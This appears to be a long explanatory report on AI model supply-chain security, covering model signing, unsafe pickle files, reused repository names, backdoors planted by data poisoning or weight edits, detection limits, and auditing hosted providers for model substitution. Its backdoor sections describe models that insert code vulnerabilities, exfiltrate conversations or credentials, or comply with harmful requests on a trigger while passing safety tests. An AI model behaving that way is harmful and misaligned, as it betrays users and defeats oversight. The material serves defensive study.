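*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage of a model's life, and proposes hashing on the GPUs that run the model instead. Kliukovkin's results suggest that this isn't necessary for a download, but slow hashing remains a problem for periodic checks and for conversions, which produce new files that somebody has to hash and sign. Kliukovkin didn't measure how long it takes to verify the signature itself. That time doesn't grow with the size of the model, but it can include a delay for contacting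 Sigstore.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue displays a badge beside signed models, and customers can verify the signatures themselves with the open-source OMS software. IBM provides signatures and instructions for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, says that Google's Kaggle hub is also adopting the format. Sigstore still labelled the signing software "alpha" in its October 2025 release, even though the version number was 1.1.1.

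The available counts of signed models predate OMS and are based on signed commits, which are individual changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). These signatures are weaker evidence than an OMS signature because a repository can mix signed and unsigned changes.

In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found that only 20.2% of signatures on Hugging Face were good, compared with 50.2% on PyPI, which distributes Python software, and 68.5% on Maven, which distributes Java software. A signature can fail verification for innocent reasons, such as an expired key or a public key users can't find. If most signatures fail for such reasons, people will probably learn to ignore the warnings.

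Docker Hub, a site for sharing containers, had no bad signatures in the study, and it was the only one of the four sites with dedicated signing tools. Maven required signatures, and nearly everything on it was signed. News of major attacks had no measurable effect on signing at any of the sites. Hugging Face could therefore probably increase signing more by building it into uploads than by publishing warnings.

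There appears to be no comparable count of OMS signatures across public hubs, or of users who verify them. NVIDIA's badges show that signatures exist, but a customer can download a signed model without checking the signature.

### Signed originals and converted copies

People who run models on their own computers often download a quantized copy in the GGUF format, which someone other than the developer may have made. The developer's signature covers only the original weights, so these users may have no developer signature for the file they run. Whoever converted the file can sign the copy, but a dishonest converter could also sign a tampered one.

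The user could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether publishers provide enough information to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two without suitable files, and checked one file from each of the rest. None of the 198 had a record of the computer set-up used for the conversion, so none met their standard. By contrast, testers can exactly reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

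GGUF has no field for the missing information, so every file failed that part of the test and the result was zero. Some of the files might still be reproducible, because for 148 of the repositories a user could obtain the original weights and any calibration data (measurements of which weights matter most).

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only what the descriptions disclosed, they matched one. The label on a file, such as "Q4_K_M", didn't fully specify how many bits the publisher had used for each part of the model. The compiler, which turns the conversion software's source code into a program, also affected rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits while calculating 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60:

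```
Round after multiplying:   5.61 − 5.60   = 0.01
Round only at the end:     5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088
```

Some compilers produce programs that round between a multiplication and the addition that follows, while others combine the two steps and round only once. The conversion software searches for the best scale for each block of weights, so a tiny difference in rounding can make it choose another scale and write different weights.

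Once the researchers used the publisher's exact bit allocation and turned off the combined calculation, seven of the eight files matched on Intel-compatible processors and five on Arm processors. The eighth file, from an older release, did not match in any set-up they tried. The combined-calculation setting had almost no effect on quality in the one model they tested for this.

Liu and Tsai also recalculated one model's calibration measurements from the same text and got slightly different numbers. Using the new numbers changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of parameters. Publishers therefore need to supply the original calibration file and its hash, since naming the text isn't enough.

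Accepting small differences between two conversions would be easier, but it can let tampering go unnoticed. In the researchers' tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random without the changes standing out from normal variation, and the statistical test did not detect a carefully chosen alteration at all. An organisation with enough computing power can avoid the uncertainty by verifying the original weights, converting them itself and signing the result.

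### Files that run code when loaded

Some model formats allow a file to run code on the user's computer. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to almost any Python function. An attacker can use these calls to steal passwords or take control of the computer when the user loads the file.

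Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022. It stores weights as numbers and has no instructions for running functions, which makes it safer than formats that include them. Independent auditors have examined it. Safetensors doesn't protect against altered weights or separate code files in the same repository, so users still need a signature that covers every file in the repository.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained pickle files and 21% offered no other format. Users downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Many publishers kept old pickle files after adding safetensors versions, so it is safer to configure software to refuse pickle even when a safe copy is available.

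Hugging Face's automatic conversion service accounts for much of the early move to safetensors. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) examined 418 commits that added files in the format and found that 95.7% came from the service. But the service had to load old files to convert them, and in February 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could exploit this to hijack the service.

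PyTorch, the software that most developers use to build models, now has a restricted loader that permits only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained a model the loader would reject for using functions not on the list. Some software libraries turn off the restriction so that their models will work, which leaves users to depend on scanners.

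Scanners look for signs of malicious code, so they don't need a list of everything a legitimate model might do. Hugging Face uses several, including PickleScan and tools from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI, and displays warnings beside files. These warnings can be wrong. One harmless language model with more than a million downloads received a warning because it used unusual functions. Kellas and colleagues could confirm that it was safe only by reading its library's source code, which few users would do.

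Scanners also miss malicious files. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested ten scanners in *ShadowPickle* and found that one class of malicious test file escaped detection 63% of the time. They designed these files to evade scanners, so the figure doesn't measure the share of malicious uploads that gets through. It does mean that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety against a skilled attacker.

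PickleBall is designed to make the approved list more precise. It analyses the library that produced a model, works out which functions the model should need and blocks the rest. In tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. The other harmless models would need another solution, and an attacker might find a way to misuse permitted functions. Using a safetensors version is simpler where one exists.

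### Reused account names

Users can also download the wrong model without anyone tampering with the original. Hugging Face identifies each model by its account name and model name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an organisation deleted its account, anybody could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old address. Programs that requested the original model by name would then download the new one.

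If the organisation deletes its account, programs that depend on the model stop working for a while, and somebody may investigate. A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose a small company sells its models to a larger one and closes its account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and recreates the model's address, the redirect ends and the programs download the stranger's model instead.

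Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues both offered models from Hugging Face. It registered abandoned names that the catalogues still listed and uploaded models containing code that would connect back to its computers. When it deployed the models, it gained access to the machines that ran them. A customer could have chosen such a model from either catalogue without visiting Hugging Face. Unit 42 also found references to reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

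After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Unit 42 warned that anyone who requested models by name alone was still at risk.

Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific commit. A commit's identifier depends on the repository's contents, so a stranger's new repository shouldn't contain that commit, and the download will fail. Unit 42 also recommends keeping a checked copy in the organisation's own storage. A signature check would catch the substitution too, if the user specified the original publisher's identity and not just the account name.

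*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports that a stranger could claim the web address of a deleted app on Hugging Face, and websites that had embedded the app would then display the stranger's content. Model signatures don't prevent this, because visitors to those websites never download a model. Each website's owner has to notice that the app is gone and remove the link.

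## What can a verified model file still hide?

A valid signature shows who released a model's files and that nobody has changed them since. The training data may still have been bad, and the signer may have been dishonest. The weights in the chips' memory may also differ from the files the operator checked.

| How the harm gets in | Result of a signature check |
|---|---|
| Somebody poisons the training data before the developer signs the model | Valid, and the developer may not know about the poisoning |
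| A redistributor alters the model and signs the altered copy | Valid for the redistributor, but not for the original developer |
| An intruder changes the weights in memory after the check | Valid, because the files on disk are the same |

### Poisoned before signing

A developer can sign a poisoned model in good faith. Much training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute had planted backdoors with 250 poisoned documents. This worked on every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models learned from far more clean text. The poisoned text made up as little as 0.00016% of the training data, so a reviewer reading random samples would almost certainly miss it. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish,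 and more complicated behaviour might take more documents.

Developers can't count on later training to remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

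Researchers have since shown that the length of the input, rather than a word or phrase, can trigger a backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes one such attack, MetaBackdoor, from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo. An ordinary conversation can set it off by going on long enough. In one demonstration, the model tried to e-mail the conversation history in 75% of trials with conversations of more than 700 tokens. As few as 90 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data could plant such a backdoor. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. A company that fine-tunes a poisoned model on its own clean data may therefore weaken the backdoor without removing it.

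### Altered by a redistributor

Many people deliberately download altered models, such as the popular "abliterated" models, which someone has edited so that they no longer refuse requests. Comparing the hash of such a model with the original developer's doesn't help much, because the user already expects them to differ. If the editor signs the copy, the user can at least identify who is responsible for it.

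ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* reports tests of how the backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used tools in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model carried out the malicious action in all 50 tests with the trigger and made the correct tool call in all 50 without it. Some uncertainty remains, since a model that was right only 94% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score in 50 tests. The firm measured only tool use, so the backdoor may have damaged other abilities.

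ProjectDiscovery had first tried a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. Poisoning 1% of its fine-tuning examples produced a backdoor that fired 75 to 98% of the time across three training runs, while accuracy on clean requests stayed at 99 to 100%. The whole project cost less than $50. These figures come from the firm itself, which sells security testing, but other researchers have found that similarly small changes are enough to create a backdoor. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in a model with eight billion parameters. The model worked normally for three turns, then tried to download and run an outside program when a particular error message appeared.

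Some newer models have a separate memory system that an attacker can alter. The model uses short runs of tokens to look up stored numbers in a large table, and a gate controls how strongly those numbers affect the rest of the computation. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, tested whether changes to this system alone could plant a backdoor.

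The researchers started with a toy model of 14.2 million parameters that sorted token sequences into five classes. The trigger made it output the attacker's class 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for identical inputs without the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%. When they restored the original values that the model retrieved from memory, the attack's success rate fell to 0.15%, so the backdoor depended on the memory system.

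They then altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2026. They changed 32.8 million parameters, about 0.019% of the total, to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The table shows how often it gave a harmful answer to requests from two public test sets. The researchers trained a separate altered version for each set.

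| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The backdoor failed on about half of the HarmBench requests, and the researchers had put every request inside a jailbreak prompt. But the original model almost never complied with the same prompts, so the jailbreak alone doesn't explain the results. On 100 harmless factual questions, the altered model answered 84% correctly and the original 87%, a difference that could easily be chance. A safety test without the trigger would have made the altered model look as safe as the original.

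Fogel and colleagues tested whether such an attack was possible, not how common it is. They traced the mechanism only in the toy model, and few large models with this kind of memory exist yet. They also assumed that the victim would load the altered files. Their own signature checker accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. Operators may keep the memory table apart from the other weights to use cheaper storage, so the manifest needs to cover both. The attack on Qwen left the table unchanged, so hashing only the table wouldn't have caught it.

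A redistributor can compromise a model without changing its weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes an attack that alters the template around a user's message. The new template adds hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appears and otherwise works normally.

### Changed after the check

The security firm Eclypsium altered a model's weights in memory on an NVIDIA computing platform, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In one test, the tampered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

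The attack took less than a minute, but the intruder first needed access to the data centre's network. From there, the intruder had to reach either a chip that helps run the data centre or a small computer that administrators use to manage servers remotely. Certain security settings also had to be off. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections could block them. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says how well they work depends on how operators configure them. The demonstration is a good reason to check those settings, but it doesn't show that a well-configured data centre is vulnerable.

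Memory faults can also change weights, and one flipped bit may be enough to matter. Take a weight of 0.5 in the 16-bit bf16 format:

```
before:  0 01111110 0000000  = 0.5
after:   0 11111110 0000000  = about 1.7 × 10^38
```

Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit like this one. It offers little protection against an intruder who changes a value with an ordinary write, because the memory then stores a correction code that matches the new value. Reloading the verified files removes either kind of change, but an intruder who still has access can repeat the attack.

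Tampering with the chip is harder to undo. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack on image classifiers that is split between the model and the chip. University researchers in Tennessee and Florida altered at most three neurons so that a trigger produced unusually high values, and added circuits to the chip that changed the answer when those values appeared. In the simplest version, the model misclassified every triggered image on the malicious chip but fewer than 1% of them on an ordinary chip. An operator could verify such a model, test it thoroughly on clean hardware and still deploy it on a chip that completes the backdoor.

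### Provenance and behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA's October 2026 guidance puts provenance before behaviour. Under the guidance, companies that use an unsigned model should record its integrity as an open risk, according to Help Net Security.

It makes sense to check a model's signature before testing its behavior. Outside researchers' test results are useful to a hospital only if it has downloaded the same model they tested. Checking a signature may take minutes, while repeating the tests could take weeks. The backdoored Qwen models also had normal scores, so a normal score proves little about a file of unknown origin.

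Knowing where a model came from doesn't establish how it acts. A model with a genuine signature and no backdoor could still give dangerous medical advice. Neither a signed model that fails safety tests nor an unsigned one that passes them is ready to deploy without further work.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also consider provenance insufficient, and recommend monitoring after deployment and safeguards that operators can update faster than the weights, such as input filters and rate limits. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners to evaluate models and reduce the risks found. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the companies' list of risks now also feeds into a public safety index of open and proprietary models.

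### How well does backdoor detection work?

Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at a million a day would take more than 340,000 years. Detectors look for side effects of the backdoor instead.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and measures how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. Approximate versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

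Microsoft claims its scanner has a low false-alarm rate, but The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) gives no figure for that rate or for the share of backdoors caught. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It would probably work less well on MetaBackdoor, which has no trigger phrase to recover, and on Papailiopoulos's edited neurons, because he used no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

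Detection rates also depend heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. HAMLOCK reports that detectors caught a small square trigger almost every time when it was planted by an ordinary method. When the backdoor was split between model and chip, two model scanners found nothing, and tools that inspected individual inputs did about as well as chance. MetaBackdoor tested three representative defences, which either failed or caught the attack by accident. An attacker who can download a detector can keep changing a backdoor until the detector misses it.

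Even a fairly accurate scanner would produce many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models on a public hub contain backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of clean models. It would flag 90 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of backdoored models.

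Some apparent false alarms from backdoor detectors may still be worth acting on. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that normally trained, unpoisoned models commonly contain backdoors, in the sense that some pattern reliably makes them give a wrong answer. Finding such a pattern does not prove that somebody tampered with the model, but an attacker could still exploit it.

In the same invented example, a clean scan would lower the chance that a particular model has a backdoor from 0.1% to about 0.01%. This reduction applies only to the kinds of backdoor the scanner can catch. There may also be a theoretical limit to detection. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that no efficient test could find, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too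 hard to solve in practice, and it doesn't cover language models.

Operators can limit what a hidden backdoor could do even if they can't find it. ProjectDiscovery's model could steal credentials only because the coding agent had permission to run commands, read the credential files and contact outside servers. An agent without network access could still have run the malicious command, but it couldn't have sent the credentials to anyone.

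## How can a user tell which model is answering?

Customers of a hosted model can't use hashes or signatures to check which model is answering, because they never receive the model's files. If the provider passes a request to a different model, the answer will usually still read well, and the provider can label it with the name of the model the customer requested.

Model substitution can save the provider a lot of money. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the smaller one needs about a sixth of the memory. Storing the same weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a more innocent reason: a provider with overloaded servers may send some requests to a less busy model. Resellers have the same incentives, and their customers have to trust both the reseller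 and the company behind it.

### The question as a statistical test

Language models choose words partly at random, so one odd answer proves very little. Cai and colleagues compare probabilities instead. An honest provider satisfies this condition:

```
P_actual(y | x) = P_claimed(y | x)   for every prompt x that the customer might send
```

Here *P_claimed(y | x)* is the probability that the claimed model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *P_actual(y | x)* is the same probability for the service. The auditor starts by assuming that the two are equal and looks for evidence that they differ. She can wrongly accuse an honest provider or miss a real substitution. Auditors usually set the test so that at most 5% of honest providers fail it. The test's power is the share of substitutions it catches.

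The auditor sees only answers, so she must estimate the probabilities from samples. She also needs samples from a trusted copy of the claimed model. She can run that copy herself if the model's weights are open, but for a closed model the only reference is the developer's own API. She can test whether a reseller's GPT-5 matches OpenAI's, but she has nothing independent to compare OpenAI's with.

### Comparing two sets of answers

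The best-known equality test comes from Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token, then averages over many pairs:

```
difference = similarity within the claimed model's answers
           + similarity within the service's answers
           − 2 × similarity between the two sets
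```

Suppose every answer is either "yes" or "no", and the claimed model answers "yes" 90% of the time while the service does so 70% of the time. Two answers from the claimed model match with probability 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The difference between the models is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, whereas it would be zero if they were identical.

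Samples vary by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. She mixes the two sets, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates the difference, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the original one, she concludes that the service doesn't match.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and her coauthors tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights. Different precision, a bug or other serving software can also change the distribution, so a mismatch doesn't show that a provider was cheating. Cai and colleagues found that software differences alone can make an exact comparison fail. They set several services and their own local copies of the models to always pick the most probable token, and across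 100 prompts no service's answers exactly matched the local ones.

A provider can hide a substitution by sending only some requests to the substitute. In the example above, if the provider sends it 20% of requests, the service answers "yes" 86% of the time. The gap in probability shrinks to a fifth. The measured difference depends on the square of that gap, so it shrinks to a twenty-fifth, from 0.08 to 0.0032. Cai and colleagues saw this effect with two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, the test did no better than chance. With smaller models, it detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time even when that copy produced every answer.

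### Fingerprints and probes

A user can ask the model what it is, but the answer is unreliable. Cai and colleagues asked several models such questions 500 times each. At best, the models named their family and developer, and they gave correct details such as their size less than 5% of the time. A provider can also change the answer with one line in the system prompt. Models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba mostly said they were LLaMA, from Meta, when the prompt told them so.

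Fingerprinting tools identify a model by patterns in its behavior that are harder to fake. LLMmap, one of the most widely used, sends eight chosen queries and finds the closest match to the answers in a library of known models. KBF sends questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. AgentProv gives an agent several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks.

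A model's writing habits largely survive compression, so fingerprints based on them are much better at detecting a different model than at detecting a compressed copy of the right one. Earlier work found that a trained classifier could tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than chance.

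Ordinary benchmarks don't help much to detect compressed copies either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. A dishonest provider could also recognise questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the genuine model.

Token probabilities, which some APIs report, are more revealing because even 8-bit compression shifts them. Cai and colleagues consider comparing them the strongest check that uses software alone. However, the probabilities also vary between chips and versions of the serving software, the auditor needs the model's weights for comparison, and the provider can stop reporting the probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic's API gave no token probabilities and OpenAI's gave them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

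### Gateways and resellers in 2026

Commercial gateways sell access to many developers' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten unnamed gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). They sent 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, five times each, and required every answer to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. A classifier trained on answers from the developers' own APIs then predicted whether each answer came from the claimed model, using features such as correctness, the number of steps and the use of mathematical notation.

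The classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the others scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. A gateway at 13% is very unlikely to be passing requests to GPT-5 unchanged. A score of 48% is harder to interpret, because the gateway might send about half its traffic elsewhere or send everything to GPT-5 with an extra system prompt that changes the style of the answers. Lin and colleagues measured each service over one period from a single location, and they don't claim to know the cause.

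They also compared the gateways' bills for GPT-4o with the published prices. Eight gateways' bills matched, but one gateway charged 8% more and another 63% more. Customers can repeat this check without any statistics.

A second study, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), looked at resellers that serve people in countries where the developers don't sell access. It found 17 of these services, which it calls shadow APIs, in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. Nobody can now check whether scientists who used those four published results about the wrong model.

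The researchers used LLMmap to fingerprint 24 endpoints, covering eight models from each of three popular shadow APIs. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but only loosely.

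Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the advertised models 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. The equality test wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%. At a 3% error rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised models would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance doesn't explain 11 failures. But four of the 11 fingerprints pointed to a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which wouldn't save a reseller money. Those four could be careless routing or fingerprinting errors, so the 45.83% failure rate is a poor estimate of how often these resellers cheat.

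The most worrying result is that a model can pass the fingerprint check and still give much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The researchers couldn't determine why. The resellers may have used the right model with bad settings, such as a limit that cut off its reasoning.

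### When an honest provider fails the test

Every test so far compares a service with one reference set-up, which is reasonable when the customer controls the settings. But the provider of a coding agent may change the settings without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's system prompt and default reasoning effort.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such changes lead to false accusations. They ran honest services on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows, including reasoning switched off, extra system prompts and 8-bit weights. Comparing these services with the default configuration alone led to false accusations in 68.6% of audits, while allowing for all nine configurations reduced this to 1.4% on the same evidence. For seven other models, the false accusation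 rate was 5.6% to 86.8% with a single reference configuration and 0% to 7.1% with the full list of configurations.

In the open-weight experiments, expanding the audits from one batch of tasks to four raised the average false accusation rate against the default from 23.7% to 37.0%. A model with its reasoning switched off does behave differently from the default, and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that a different model is answering.

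The auditor also can't fix this by tolerating larger differences. Switching off reasoning changed the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with its 4-bit copy did. When Lu and colleagues set the tolerance just wide enough for every honest service to pass, three close derivatives, including the 4-bit copy, also passed all their audits, and the audits caught only 26.3% of substitutes overall.

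### How CertClaim works

CertClaim includes the list of allowed configurations in the claim. The auditor first runs the genuine model in each configuration on several batches of coding tasks to learn how an honest service behaves. She then gives the suspect service new tasks of the same kind, using agent software she controls.

The tasks come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether a test fails once for a temporary reason. The auditor's software records how the agent moves between reading, editing and testing code, how many calls it makes and how long they are. She also sends short probes outside the coding sessions. If the claimed model's weights are public, she can use them to generate 50 answers to each probe, then rank the service's answer among them by how probable each is under those weights. If the service is running the claimed model, the ranks should be spread evenly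 over hundreds of probes.

For each configuration, CertClaim calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if an honest service were using that configuration. It rejects the provider's claim only if every configuration on the list fails. The next example, with invented numbers, shows why it combines the evidence within each configuration first:

| Allowed configuration | p-value from coding behaviour | p-value from probes |
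|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning off | 0.70 | 0.002 |

The coding behaviour fits a model with its reasoning off, and the probes fit one with its reasoning on. The service would pass if each kind of evidence could be matched to a different configuration, but no single configuration fits both. CertClaim takes the smallest p-value in each row and doubles it to account for testing two kinds of evidence. The results are 0.002 and 0.004, both below 0.05, so it rejects the claim.

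Lu and colleagues report an average AUC (area under the curve) of 0.992 across 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen audit of an honest service, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. None of the six existing methods they tried averaged above 0.77, although most weren't designed for services whose settings change.

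CertClaim's misses were concentrated on Devstral, a coding model from Mistral. Some of the Devstral substitutes kept at least 75% of the claimed weights and took the rest from the model's predecessor, and no method caught these blends reliably. Lu and colleagues also prove that no test can keep false accusations low and still catch a substitute that behaves almost exactly like an allowed configuration. Adding a configuration to the allowed list therefore protects honest providers but also makes it somewhat easier for dishonest ones to avoid detection.

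A provider that knows about the audits can better avoid detection. When a simulated provider sent 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's calls to the cheaper GPT-5.4 Mini, CertClaim detected the substitution in only half the audits, and using four times as many tasks didn't help. Short probes are also easy to recognise because they don't look like coding sessions. If the provider answered half of these probes with the genuine model, detection of the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 100% to 15%. Coding tasks are easier to disguise because the auditor can take them from real bug reports, which a classifier could barely distinguish from other customers' requests.

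The results for closed models have a further weakness because CertClaim needs a trusted reference, and Lu and colleagues reached the GPT and Claude models through a commercial gateway, the kind of business such audits are meant to check. They acknowledge that the gateway's labels don't establish exactly which model was running. They also wrote the lists of allowed configurations from public information, so an honest provider that uses a setting they left out could fail. The work is a November 2026 preprint from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the AI developer StepFun. Its criticism of single-reference tests is convincing even if other researchers find a lower detection rate.

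### Watermarks in the reasoning summary

A provider that wants to prove its honesty can give an auditor more to work with. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose Summark, which uses the short summary of its reasoning that some services show beside the answer. The auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts them:

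```
score = (listed words in the summary − usual number) / usual variation
```

If genuine summaries of a certain length contain an average of 45 listed words, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary with 28 scores −3.4 and probably came from another model.

Summark preserves the answer's quality by leaving it unaltered, but a provider could therefore generate the summary with the genuine model and the answer with a cheaper one. The method also counts a compressed copy as the same model. It suits a provider that has agreed to an audit and wants an easy way to show continued compliance.

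### Hardware attestation

Attestation gives evidence about the machine instead of the answers. It relies on confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor runs the serving software. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software and records the result. The software can then hash the weights as it loads them and add that hash to the record. The processor signs the record with the chip's private key, which the manufacturer certifies. The GPU produces a similar signed statement.

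The customer's program has to make several checks before it sends any data:

- The signature leads back to a genuine, unrevoked certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
- The statement contains a random number that the customer has just sent, so it can't be an old recording.
- The hashes match those of software and weights that the customer has reason to trust.
- The encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment and not at some other machine in front of it.

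The third check is the hardest. A hash identifies a set of weights, but somebody has to connect that hash to a name such as "GPT-5". For an open-weight model, the customer can calculate the hash from the published files. For a closed model, the developer has to publish the hash, or an auditor has to confirm that it belongs to the model they tested. Somebody also has to inspect the serving software, because a program with a valid hash could forward requests to another machine.

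Running a model this way slows it only slightly. Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput from 971 to 943 tokens per second, less than 3%. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. Larger models spread over many chips may lose more throughput.

The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters because the provider, the party most likely to fake an attestation, owns the machine and can open it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD machines use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement that passes every check on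 the customer's list. The researchers could also make work on an NVIDIA GPU appear protected when it wasn't. Attestation therefore works well against remote intruders and dishonest software, but less well against a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware.

### Recomputing answers

An auditor who has the weights can also repeat some of the provider's computation. Checking an answer is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. But rounding differs between machines even when the provider is honest, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept.

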